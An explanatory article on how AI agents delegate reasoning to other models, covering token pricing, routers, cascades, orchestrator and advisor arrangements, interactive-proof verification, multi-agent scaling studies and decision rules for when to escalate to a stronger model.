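# How AI agents delegate expensive reasoning and check the results

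## What does it mean for an AI agent to delegate reasoning?

An AI agent delegates reasoning when it gives a problem to another agent or model and uses the answer. It may do this because it cannot solve the problem, or because another system would solve it sooner or for less money. Either way, the agent has not worked out the answer itself, so it has to decide how far to rely on it. Engineers began building such handoffs only recently, but the theory of checking them dates to the 1980s, when computer scientists began to study how a weak computer could check the results of a much stronger one.

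### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces another sequence of tokens. Inference is a single run of this program. The model's context is the input to that run, including the instructions, the question and any documents. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the context can contain.

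Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, while a reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on a coffee bean. Each token of that reasoning costs money, so the cost of inference depends on how long a model reasons as well as on which model is used.

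An agent is a program built around such a model. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most current agents share: the program calls the model, carries out whatever action the model requests (reading a file, running a command, searching the web), adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Some of the available tools are themselves models or agents. The program handles a call to another model much as it handles reading a file, by sending a request and getting text back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition of an agent, alongside creating files and acting on the web.

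The delegator is the agent that hands over a reasoning task, and the delegate is the agent or model that does the reasoning. A delegate may be a central reasoner, which is one strong, costly model that many agents consult, or a specialist, which is better or cheaper at one kind of task. A cheap agent can consult a strong advisor, and a strong orchestrator can plan a job and pass the pieces to cheap helpers.

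### Why an agent delegates

The most obvious reason to delegate is price. The AI company Anthropic lists its models' prices per million tokens on its *Pricing* page. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in general release, costs $8 for input and $40 for output. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, costs $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth as much. The page also gives the example of an hour of coding on Claude Opus 5.5, a model between the two, which uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 50 cents in tokens. The same tokens would cost a dollar on Fable 5.2 and about a cent on Haiku 5.5. The comparison is rough because two models rarely use the same number of tokens on a task, and Haiku's prices rise fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

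A single call can also be expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that having the earlier Claude Fable 5 condense a coding session's history from 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would cost $8 for reading and $5 for writing. At 65 tokens a second, the writing alone would take about 26 minutes.

Small models are also faster, though the difference in speed is smaller than the difference in price. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, an independent comparison of the previous generation, the small model produced 109 tokens a second and the large one 65. A delegator can save more time by running many delegates in parallel. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that in the company's tests the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand.

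Models also differ in skill. The same independent comparison gave the large model 53 points on an index of general ability and the small one 17, and the small model can't solve some problems that the large one can, however much is spent running it. Which model is stronger also depends on the task. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.2 leads on most tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. The margin is small, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead. An agent with access to both models might reasonably send them different work.

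The last reason to delegate is limited context. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company's current models accept a million tokens of context, but long jobs still fill it. Quality also tends to fall as the input grows, an effect known as context rot, so the useful limit is often well below the official one. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on training models to delegate research, describes the usual remedy, which is to give a subtask to a separate instance that starts with its own context and take back only a condensed result. The delegate can be an exact copy of the delegator, so it doesn't have to be stronger or cheaper. The drawback is that the delegator never sees most of what the delegate read.

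### More than splitting a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves more than dividing a job into pieces. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, clarifies roles, boundaries and intent, and gives the parties some way to establish trust.

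When an agent that maintains a shop's website hands a database fault to a specialist, it splits the task by recognising that the fault is a separate job. It gives the specialist authority, which here is permission to read the database and perhaps to change it. The specialist takes on responsibility for repairing the fault or reporting that it could not. If the specialist wipes the customer records, someone has to answer for that. In a chain where A delegates to B and B to C, Tomašev and colleagues would have B answer to A for C's mistakes.

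*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, starts from the legal concept of delegation, which involves a delegator, a delegate, and an obligee, who is entitled to have the task performed. When an AI agent delegates, the obligee will often be the human user. The paper's scoped delegation gives the delegate only a subset of the delegator's permissions, so the website agent could give the specialist access to only one table.

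A pure reasoning task needs very few of these formalities. A model that factors a number needs no permission to access anything, and the danger arises only when the delegator acts on the answer. Tomašev and colleagues say that sufficiently short, low-stakes tasks should skip the formalities, because negotiation and verification would take more effort than the task justifies. Their framework is a proposal, and they criticize existing systems for relying mostly on simpler rules of thumb.

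The same paper lists eleven properties of a task, four of which matter most for checking, including verifiability and reversibility. Verifiability is how easy and cheap it is to validate the outcome. Code that comes with tests is easy to verify, but open-ended research is hard, so an agent that delegates research needs either a delegate it already trusts or a lot of expensive oversight. The paper recommends splitting a task until each part can be checked. Reversibility is how far the task's effects can be undone. A bad draft of an email does no harm until the agent sends it, so the check has to come before sending.

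A task is subjective to the extent that success depends on someone's taste or opinion. If the task is to design an appealing logo, the delegator can't calculate whether the delegate succeeded and has to ask the person whose taste counts. The fourth property, which the paper calls contextuality, is how much background the task requires and how sensitive that background is. A delegate can factor a number given only that number, but to advise on settling a lawsuit it needs the files, which cost money to send and which the delegator may not be free to share. Whoever checks the advice will probably need the files too.

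### Finding an answer and checking one

Delegation can save work because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Suppose a delegator wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The simplest method is trial division, which means dividing 8051 by 2, then 3, then 5, and so on through the primes. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, divides 8051 exactly and gives 97. A delegator that receives the answer "83 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication, without trusting the delegate or knowing how it found the factors.

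The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors widens as the number grows. For the product of two fifty-digit primes, trial division would have to try more than 10⁴⁶ primes. Better methods let a computer factor numbers of that size, but the check is still a single multiplication that takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Other claims are harder to check. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives a round trip of 15,386,177 seconds, a little over 178 days. Anyone with the table of walking times can confirm that figure by adding up 81,998 numbers, but the sum does not show that no shorter route exists. Trying every alternative is impractical because there are too many, roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

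The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* page records how long it took to find the tour and to prove it optimal. Keld Helsgaun, an expert in fast search methods for such routes, found a good tour within an hour of receiving the data and the final one the next day. To prove it optimal, the team solved a relaxed version of the problem, in which the traveller may use fractions of a road. No real tour can be shorter than the relaxed optimum, so the relaxed optimum is a lower bound. The team then added constraints and split the problem into cases until the bound ruled out anything shorter than Helsgaun's final tour. This took about 44 years of processor time, spread over three months. Helsgaun's first tour was less than 0.1% longer than the final one, and measuring its length would not have indicated that a shorter tour could be found by the next day.

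The difficulty of checking a result depends more on the claim than on the subject. For example, it is easy to check that a route is no longer than a given length, but checking that it is the shortest possible can be harder than finding it.

### Was it run, and is it right?

A delegator that buys reasoning over the internet may also get less computation than it paid for. *Sable* (2026), a paper on proving what a model computed, observes that the customer of a hosted model receives only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider might save money: run a smaller model, store the model's numbers at lower precision, skip some of its layers, cut the reasoning short, or reuse an old reply to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, the customer cannot tell from the text.

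An execution check tests whether the provider ran the requested computation, while an answer check tests whether the result is right, however the delegate produced it. The terminology can be confusing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, treats an output as correct if the named model returns it for that input, even if the answer is wrong.

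An answer to the earlier riddle can pass the execution check but fail the answer check. Suppose a customer orders the model that answers without reasoning, and the provider runs exactly that model. It replies "a sugar cube". A proof of the computation would be valid, but the reply would still be wrong. A false source can cause the same problem. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' output from what the proof covers, so a model that reasons correctly from a wrong figure on a website would pass the execution check.

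An execution check can also fail when the answer is correct. Suppose a delegator pays for Fable 5.2 to factor 8051, but the provider secretly gives the job to a much smaller model, which returns 83 × 97. The factorization is correct, but an execution check would fail because a different model ran, and the delegator has paid too much.

When an answer is easy to check, an execution check mainly protects the delegator from being overcharged. It matters more when nobody can check the answer, because the delegator at least learns which model's track record applies. But it can't make that model more accurate. Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many fields, so about a quarter of its answers would be wrong even with perfect proof that it had produced them all.

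### Provers and verifiers

In the theory behind many of these checks, a prover argues for a claim and a much weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced interactive proofs in 1985, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025). In these proofs, the prover and verifier exchange messages, and the verifier may choose its questions at random.

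A standard example shows why random questions help. A colour-blind verifier holds two marbles that look identical to it, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier puts them behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. The prover can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with less than a one in a million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore good evidence that the colours differ, even though the verifier cannot see the difference.

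Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. A useful check needs both, because a verifier that accepted everything would be complete and one that rejected everything would be sound. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to AI safety, distinguishes soundness against provers with any amount of computing power from a weaker guarantee that covers only provers with realistic limits on computing time.

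These guarantees are theorems about verifiers that follow a fixed procedure, and no such theorem covers a language model acting as the verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which used off-the-shelf language models in both roles, notes that a model near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments, which breaks completeness, or miss the flaw in bad ones, which breaks soundness. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

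## How do current systems divide the work, and does it help?

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and an agent has to find the fault, repair the code and run the tests. If the job is as large as the hour of coding priced earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 would do all of it for a dollar and Claude Haiku 5.5 for a little over a cent, if Haiku can do it at all. Engineers have four common ways to get close to Fable's quality without paying Fable's price for all the work. They differ in which model is in control, how much context passes between models, and which tokens are billed at the higher rate.

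### Four ways to fix one bug

A router is a program that reads the request and picks a model before any work begins. Here it would read the bug report and send the job to either Haiku or Fable. The chosen model controls the work from start to finish and sees everything, and the customer pays that model's rate for every token, plus a little for the routing. No information is lost between models because only one works on the bug. But the router has to estimate the difficulty from the report, and either a mistyped line or two servers handling one payment at the same moment could produce the same report, "customer charged twice".

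A cascade tries the cheap model first, checks the result, and escalates to the strong model if the result fails. Haiku is in control until the check, and Fable takes over if Haiku's repair fails. Fable may start from the bug report alone or also receive the failed attempt. The customer always pays for Haiku's attempt and the check, but pays for Fable only after a failure. Course slides from UT Austin describe a cheap call that fails as "paid rework".

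If the cheap attempt passes with probability p, the average cost of the cascade is

cheap attempt + check + (1 − p) × strong attempt.

This is less than the cost of the strong model alone whenever p is greater than (cheap attempt + check) ÷ strong attempt. If the shop's existing tests serve as a free check, the cascade saves money when Haiku succeeds on more than 1.25% of such jobs.

The saving shrinks when the two models are closer in price and the check isn't free. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, tested several arrangements on ten invented car-insurance claims, twice each. The agent had to follow a manual of about 12,000 tokens and approve each claim, deny it, or send it to a supervisor or the fraud team. Haiku 4.5 got 11 of its 20 verdicts right, at 1.9 cents a claim. Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's class between Haiku and Opus, got all 20 right at 5 cents. A cascade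 from Haiku to Sonnet would average about 4.2 cents if a free check caught all of Haiku's errors. A check that cost more than 0.8 cents would eliminate the saving, and it would cost 1.2 cents at full price just to have Haiku reread the manual. A cascade therefore makes sense mainly when the delegator can check answers cheaply.

In the third arrangement, an orchestrator splits the job among workers and stays in control. Fable might tell one Haiku worker to search the payment code, another to read the server logs, and a third to write a test that reproduces the double charge. Each worker gets only its instructions and the files it opens, and sends back a summary. The customer pays Fable's rate for the plan and for reading the summaries, and Haiku's rate for the rest. If the worker that read the logs leaves out the one line that shows two servers at work, Fable can't tell from the summary that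 the line exists.

In an executor-advisor system, the cheaper model is in control instead. Haiku reads the code, edits it and runs the tests, and it consults Fable when it can't settle a decision. In Anthropic's version, Fable receives the whole conversation so far and returns short advice. The customer pays Fable's rate for reading the conversation and writing the advice, and Haiku's rate for everything else. The advisor has nearly all the context that the executor has, but the executor has to recognize when to consult it.

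Passing a long conversation to a second model also adds cost because the second model can't reuse the first one's prompt cache. A model first processes its prompt into an internal state, which the provider can cache for the next call. Martin (2026) points out in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that the cache works only for the model that produced it. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for cached input to Fable 5.2, one fortieth of the price of fresh input. If Fable has been running all along, it can reread a conversation of 100,000 tokens for 2 cents. If it takes over from Haiku, its first reading costs 80 cents.

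### What an advisor adds

Anthropic has sold the executor-and-advisor arrangement as a ready-made tool since April 2026. The executor decides when to call the advisor but can't add a question or any other text to the call. Anthropic's server forwards the full transcript, including the instructions, the list of tools and every result so far. The advisor has no tools of its own, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, so it can't open a file or run a test to check the transcript. It typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, but only the 400 to 700 tokens of advice reach the executor. Some newer advisors return encrypted advice that the executor can use but the customer's software can't read. A customer investigating a failed repair may therefore be unable to check whether the advice was bad.

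The advisor writes little, but reading the transcript adds to its cost. At Fable 5.2's prices, 1,600 tokens of output cost 6.4 cents, the same as reading an 8,000-token transcript. One early consultation in the shop's repair, with a 10,000-token transcript, would cost about 14 cents. Three consultations, with transcripts of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, would cost about 91 cents without caching, nearly as much as giving Fable the whole job. Anthropic offers caching for the advisor's input, but it breaks even only at about three calls.

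Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of 300 real programming problems in nine languages. Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone, a gain of about eight problems, and cost 11.9% less per task. According to the footnotes, the runs also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason before it acts. With the advisor, Sonnet had thinking turned off and was given special instructions. Turning off thinking saves tokens, so it may account for some of the lower cost. It would also normally lower the score, in which case the advice helped by more than 2.7 points. These effects can't be separated using the published figures.

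The company's other main result is a cleaner comparison, because thinking was off in every run. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. With 1,266 questions, that gain is too large to be luck. Sonnet alone scored higher, at about 58%, but Haiku with its advisor cost 85% less per task and about a fifth as much per correct answer. However, nearly three in five of the answers from Haiku and its advisor were wrong, so Sonnet may be worth the extra money when the delegator has no way to identify the wrong ones.

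Later models followed the same pattern. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score at 63% of the cost, according to Anthropic's figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task. The documentation now covers Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and says the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. It also advises against using the tool for single questions, which need no planning, and for work in which every step needs the stronger model.

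Lehrburger, also at Anthropic, found a case where the advisor was not worth its cost. The table gives the results for the insurance claims, with costs averaged over both runs.

| Arrangement | Correct out of 10, in each run | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 and 4 | 1.9 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 as advisor | 9 and 7 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5 at low effort | 9 and 8 | 5.0 cents |
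| Sonnet 5 at low effort with Opus 5 as advisor | 8 and 8 | 6.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5 at medium effort | 10 and 10 | 5.0 cents |
| Five Haiku 4.5 workers, Sonnet 5 decides | 9 and 9 | 1.9 cents |

Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons and how many steps it takes. Haiku with an advisor cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort and made four errors, while Sonnet at that setting made none. The verdicts were correct on the claims where Haiku or Sonnet consulted Opus, and the errors were on borderline claims that they decided without asking. Ten claims are too few to rank arrangements that differ by one or two verdicts, and Lehrburger recommends about fifty cases and five runs before a real decision. But the failure is plausible, because a model that lacks the judgement to decide a case may also lack the judgement to see that it is hard. How an agent can learn when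 to ask is a separate problem. In Anthropic's tests, reminders that prompted an executor to ask too early were associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

The table also suggests that a fair test should compare the advisor with a better-tuned single model, not only with the same executor working alone. Martin describes a customer-support agent that never consulted a second model. It began on Opus 4.8 and ended on Sonnet 5 at low effort, with clearer rules in its instructions. On 14 tickets held out for the final test, its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 90.5% and its cost fell by about four fifths. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* adds that a stronger model often needs fewer steps and can cost less per task despite its higher price per token, which is another reason to try one model first.

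### Who should direct the work?

Anthropic recommends the orchestrator arrangement as well. The Decoder reports that in the company's tests, a Fable 5 planner with Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's BrowseComp score at 46% of the cost. This arrangement suits web search because several workers can follow different leads at once.

In November 2026 Google added an Orchestrator for programmers to Antigravity, which Google (2025) describes as a development platform whose agents plan, carry out and verify tasks across the editor, terminal and browser. One of Google's larger models, Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon, works out the plan, and the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen carries it out. If Hydrogen gets stuck, it hands control back to the larger model, an escalation like that in a cascade. According to Google's figures, reported by Xataka, the Orchestrator comes close to Carbon's success rate on Terminal-Bench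 4.1, a test of command-line work, while using 24% less quota and finishing 19% sooner. Quota is a subscription's usage allowance, so the 24% may not match the saving in computation. The difference in success rate could also matter for code that has to be right, such as payments code.

Both companies put the strongest model in charge of the plan. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* describes ToolOrchestra, a method that instead puts a small model in charge of larger ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on only 552 synthetic problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem in different ways and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An attempt earned more if it reached the right answer, cost little and finished quickly, weighted by the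 user's preferences.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the original Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% with basic tools. When it could also call larger and more specialized models, it scored 30.6%, before any training. Training then raised the score to 37.1% and cut the cost by two thirds. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to better models, while training taught the small model to use them much more sparingly. GPT-5, a much stronger model at the time, scored 35.1% with basic tools, at more than three times the cost of the trained orchestrator. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the same helpers and simply told it to orchestrate, its score fell to 21.2%. Being good at solving problems does not seem to make a model good at delegating them. Fable 5.2 now scores far higher on the exam than any of these systems, so these results are weak evidence about whether a small orchestrator would still improve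 on the best single model.

### One agent or a team, on the same budget

In most vendors' comparisons, several things change at once. A team may have more tokens than the single agent, or different instructions, and it's hard to know whether dividing the work made the difference. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold everything else equal. In the version they revised in 2026, they compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

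- Independent agents work without any contact, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- A centralized team has an orchestrator, which assigns the work and checks it over several rounds.
- In a decentralized team, all the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange messages.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran in all five arrangements on four sets of tasks, and eight of them also ran in all five on two more sets, for a total of 260 configurations. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every configuration had the same instructions and tools, and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

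| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
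| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On financial analysis, the single agent scored 34.9% and the centralized team scored 63.1%, a gain of 28 points, or 80.8%. In the planning game, the single agent scored 56.8% and the independent team scored 17.0%. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

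Fixing the shop's double charge is most like the software repair problems, on which every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues tested only 20 of these problems per configuration, so the smallest differences mean little, but the results give no reason to expect a team to help.

The token budgets may not have been equal. The single agent solved 46.6% of tasks overall and the centralized team 46.3%, so with equal budgets their successes per token should also be nearly equal. Yet the paper reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralized team. The matched budget may have covered the agents' reasoning but not the messages between them. In that case, the teams used more tokens in total and on average still did no better.

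Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Across the two programming tests, this rule matched the results for 15 of 16 model-test pairs, but it fits some of the other results less well. For example, on the office tasks, a decentralized team outperformed a single agent that already scored 62.9%.

The statistics behind the rule are also weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Their formula represents diminishing returns with a term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. This term loses statistical significance when they correct for testing many terms at once, and also when they account for all the data coming from only six sets of tasks. The single agent's score by itself remains significant after both corrections. That is good evidence that tasks which are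 easy for one agent are easy for a team, which is a different claim from diminishing returns.

More recent results also count against a fixed threshold. R&D World (2026) reproduces Anthropic's BrowseComp scores for Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. It scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, cutting failures nearly in half. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team. Extra tokens may explain part of these gains, since a company seeking its best score has no reason to give a single agent and a team the same number of tokens. But for customers who care more about accuracy than price, a team may help even when a single agent is already very good.

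### What the error and prediction figures mean

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. The factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of task failure rates, because the single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, and even a team that failed on every task would fail less than twice as often.

The paper defines two measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which for independent agents is 63.0 ÷ 53.4, or about 1.2. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. A trace is the record of everything the agents wrote and did, and Kim and colleagues used the tokens in it to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with the single agent set at 1. A high trace-level factor means that mistakes spread through the record and led to a lot of wasted work, but not necessarily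 to many more wrong answers. When the researchers accounted for their other measures, the trace-level factor by itself had no detectable effect on success.

They also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and several measures of coordination. To test it, they fitted it to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the scores of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. The formula accounted for about 37% of the variation in the scores it had not seen (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), and its typical error was only about a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average score every time. A version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the coordination measures add little.

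The formula is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random choice. But those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting scores for a new kind of task is much harder. An engineer with a task like the ones they tested could reasonably use the study to choose between a single agent and a team, but not to predict how often the chosen arrangement will succeed.

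### Mixing central and local control

A system can mix centralized and decentralized control. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, using one model and the same five agents throughout. They varied the mixture with a setting that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a central controller receives the whole task, plans it, assigns it and reviews the results. At 1, the task goes to a network of agents that decide among themselves whether to do a piece of work, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator cuts the task into pieces and sends each one at random, with weighted odds, to the central controller or the network. Settings up to 0.5 use small pieces, and higher settings use larger ones. At both 0.25 and 0.75, for example, each piece has an even chance of going to the network, but the pieces are larger at 0.75.

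In five of the six cases that Peng and colleagues examined, some mixture had a higher average accuracy than both extremes. Chance could explain this result, because thirteen of the fifteen settings they tried were mixtures. If all fifteen were equally good, a mixture would come first by chance 13 times in 15, or in about five cases out of six. They ran each setting only two or three times per case, so chance could easily have affected the order. Small pieces generally gave more consistent results from one run to the next, but no one setting was best for every subject, so an engineer would still have to find the right mixture by trial for each kind of work.

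### Why dividing the work can make it worse

Kim and colleagues trace the losses to two causes. The first is that a team has to divide its tokens. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns (rounds of reasoning and response) per task, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If each system has 4,800 tokens in total, the single agent can use about 670 per turn, the centralized team about 170 and the hybrid team about 110. Larger teams fare worse because the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their data gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

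In the planning game, most of this extra effort was wasted. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. Financial analysis is easier to divide because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third studies the effect on operations, without waiting for each other. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and it did them less thoroughly in the examples examined.

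The other cause is that agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, while a single agent keeps everything in one context. An orchestrator can make up for some of the loss by comparing the workers' reports. In the paper's count of errors, centralized teams failed to use earlier information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

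One of Lehrburger's insurance claims shows that a short summary of the rules can lead to a wrong decision even when the workers report the facts correctly. In the cheapest arrangement, five Haiku workers collected the facts of each claim, and Sonnet decided from their findings and a page of rules condensed from the manual. Both runs denied this claim, which was valid. The policyholder had not authorized the driver, but the workers reported that the driver was the policyholder's son and lived at home. The page of rules included the exclusion for unauthorized drivers but left out the manual's exception to it, so Sonnet had no reason to treat the son differently. Lehrburger could have added the missing exception, but the manual contains dozens of others.

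## When should an agent ask a stronger reasoner for help?

An agent that can call a stronger model has to weigh the price of the call against the risk of answering wrongly on its own, before it knows how its own attempt will turn out. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses decision theory to derive a rule for making this choice partway through an attempt. A router picks a model before the attempt starts, and a cascade escalates only after the attempt is complete, so neither can stop an attempt that is going badly.

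### The escalation threshold

At each step, the agent can either continue or hand the problem over for good. Five quantities determine which is cheaper:

- *b* is the agent's belief, the probability it gives to reaching the right answer by itself.
- *q* is the stronger model's reliability, the probability that it gets the answer right.
- *γ* is the fee for escalating, which covers the stronger model's work and the delay.
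- *κ* is the cost of each further step the agent takes.
- *L* is the cost of a wrong answer.

If *n* steps remain, finishing alone has an expected cost of *n*κ + (1 − *b*)*L*, and escalating now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − *q*)*L*. Whatever the agent has already spent makes no difference, because that money is gone either way. Escalating is cheaper when

γ + (1 − *q*)*L* < *n*κ + (1 − *b*)*L*,

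which rearranges to

*b* < *q* − γ/*L* + *n*κ/*L*.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. Say the stronger model is right 90% of the time, a call costs $1, a wrong answer costs $10, and each further step costs 1 cent. With 50 steps left, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.85. An agent with a belief of 0.82 should escalate, because that costs $2 on average ($1 for the call, plus a 10% chance of losing $10), while finishing alone costs $2.30. The threshold falls as the remaining work shrinks and reaches 0.80 at the end. If the agent still has a belief of 0.82 when its answer is ready, it should submit it, at an expected cost of $1.80.

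The threshold can change a lot with the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer cost $1,000, the threshold would be almost exactly 0.9, and the agent should escalate whenever the stronger model is even slightly more likely to be right. If a wrong answer cost $1, the threshold would be 0.40 with 50 steps left and below zero at the end, so the agent should never call the stronger model once it has a finished answer.

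*Pyramid MoA* (2026) derives the same rule for a finished answer, using the agent's chance of failure. In the example, the agent should escalate when that chance exceeds 0.20, the sum of 0.10 for the fee and 0.10 for the stronger model's own unreliability. Higher stakes shrink only the fee's part. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies escalation to a human whose judgement counts as correct by definition. That makes *q* equal to 1, so the final threshold in the example, expressed as the agent's chance of being correct, would be 0.90.

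### Why waiting can pay

The threshold is based on only two options, escalating now or finishing alone, but the agent can also work a little longer before deciding. Suppose the agent with a belief of 0.82 and 50 steps left can run a test after ten more steps. With probability 0.8 the test passes and the belief rises to 0.95. Otherwise the belief drops to 0.30. After a pass, the agent finishes alone at an expected cost of 90 cents (40 steps and a 5% chance of a wrong answer). After a failure, it escalates for $2. Including 10 cents for the ten steps, this plan costs $1.22 on average, compared with $2 for escalating at once.

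On average, the test leaves the agent's confidence at 0.82 (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30), but it is worth running because the agent will act differently depending on the result.

Shaikh calls the simple threshold myopic because it leaves out the option to wait. The optimal rule also has a threshold at every step, but finding those thresholds means working backwards from the last step, when the agent can no longer wait. Shaikh compared the two rules in a 40-step simulation in which the agent could solve 60% of the problems and the stronger model 90%. The myopic threshold started at 0.83, and the agent escalated 62% of the problems after a single step. The optimal thresholds stayed below 0.1 until the last step. With them, the agent escalated 40% of the problems in all and got more answers right (96.0% against 93.4%). Its total cost, including the cost of errors, was about 23% lower.

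The penalty for waiting was small in this simulation. If the penalty for waiting one more step were larger than the total expected penalty for escalating, the agent should escalate immediately.

### How well agents judge their own chances

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the problems for which its belief is 0.8, and likewise for other values. In the example, overconfidence is the more expensive error. An agent that has no chance of solving a problem but has a belief of 0.95 submits its answer and loses $10, when escalating would have cost $2. Underconfidence wastes only the $2 spent escalating a problem the agent was certain to solve.

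Shaikh proves that if an agent uses the myopic threshold, errors in its belief add at most *L* times their average size to the expected cost of a decision. If *L* is $10 and beliefs are off by 0.1 on average, they add at most $1. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failures look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help on 37% of problems instead of 47%.

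Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulation supports this for calibration errors as large as those it tested, which did nearly twice as much damage as using the myopic rule instead of the optimal one. If Shaikh had disguised only a tenth of the failures, the choice of rule would probably have mattered more.

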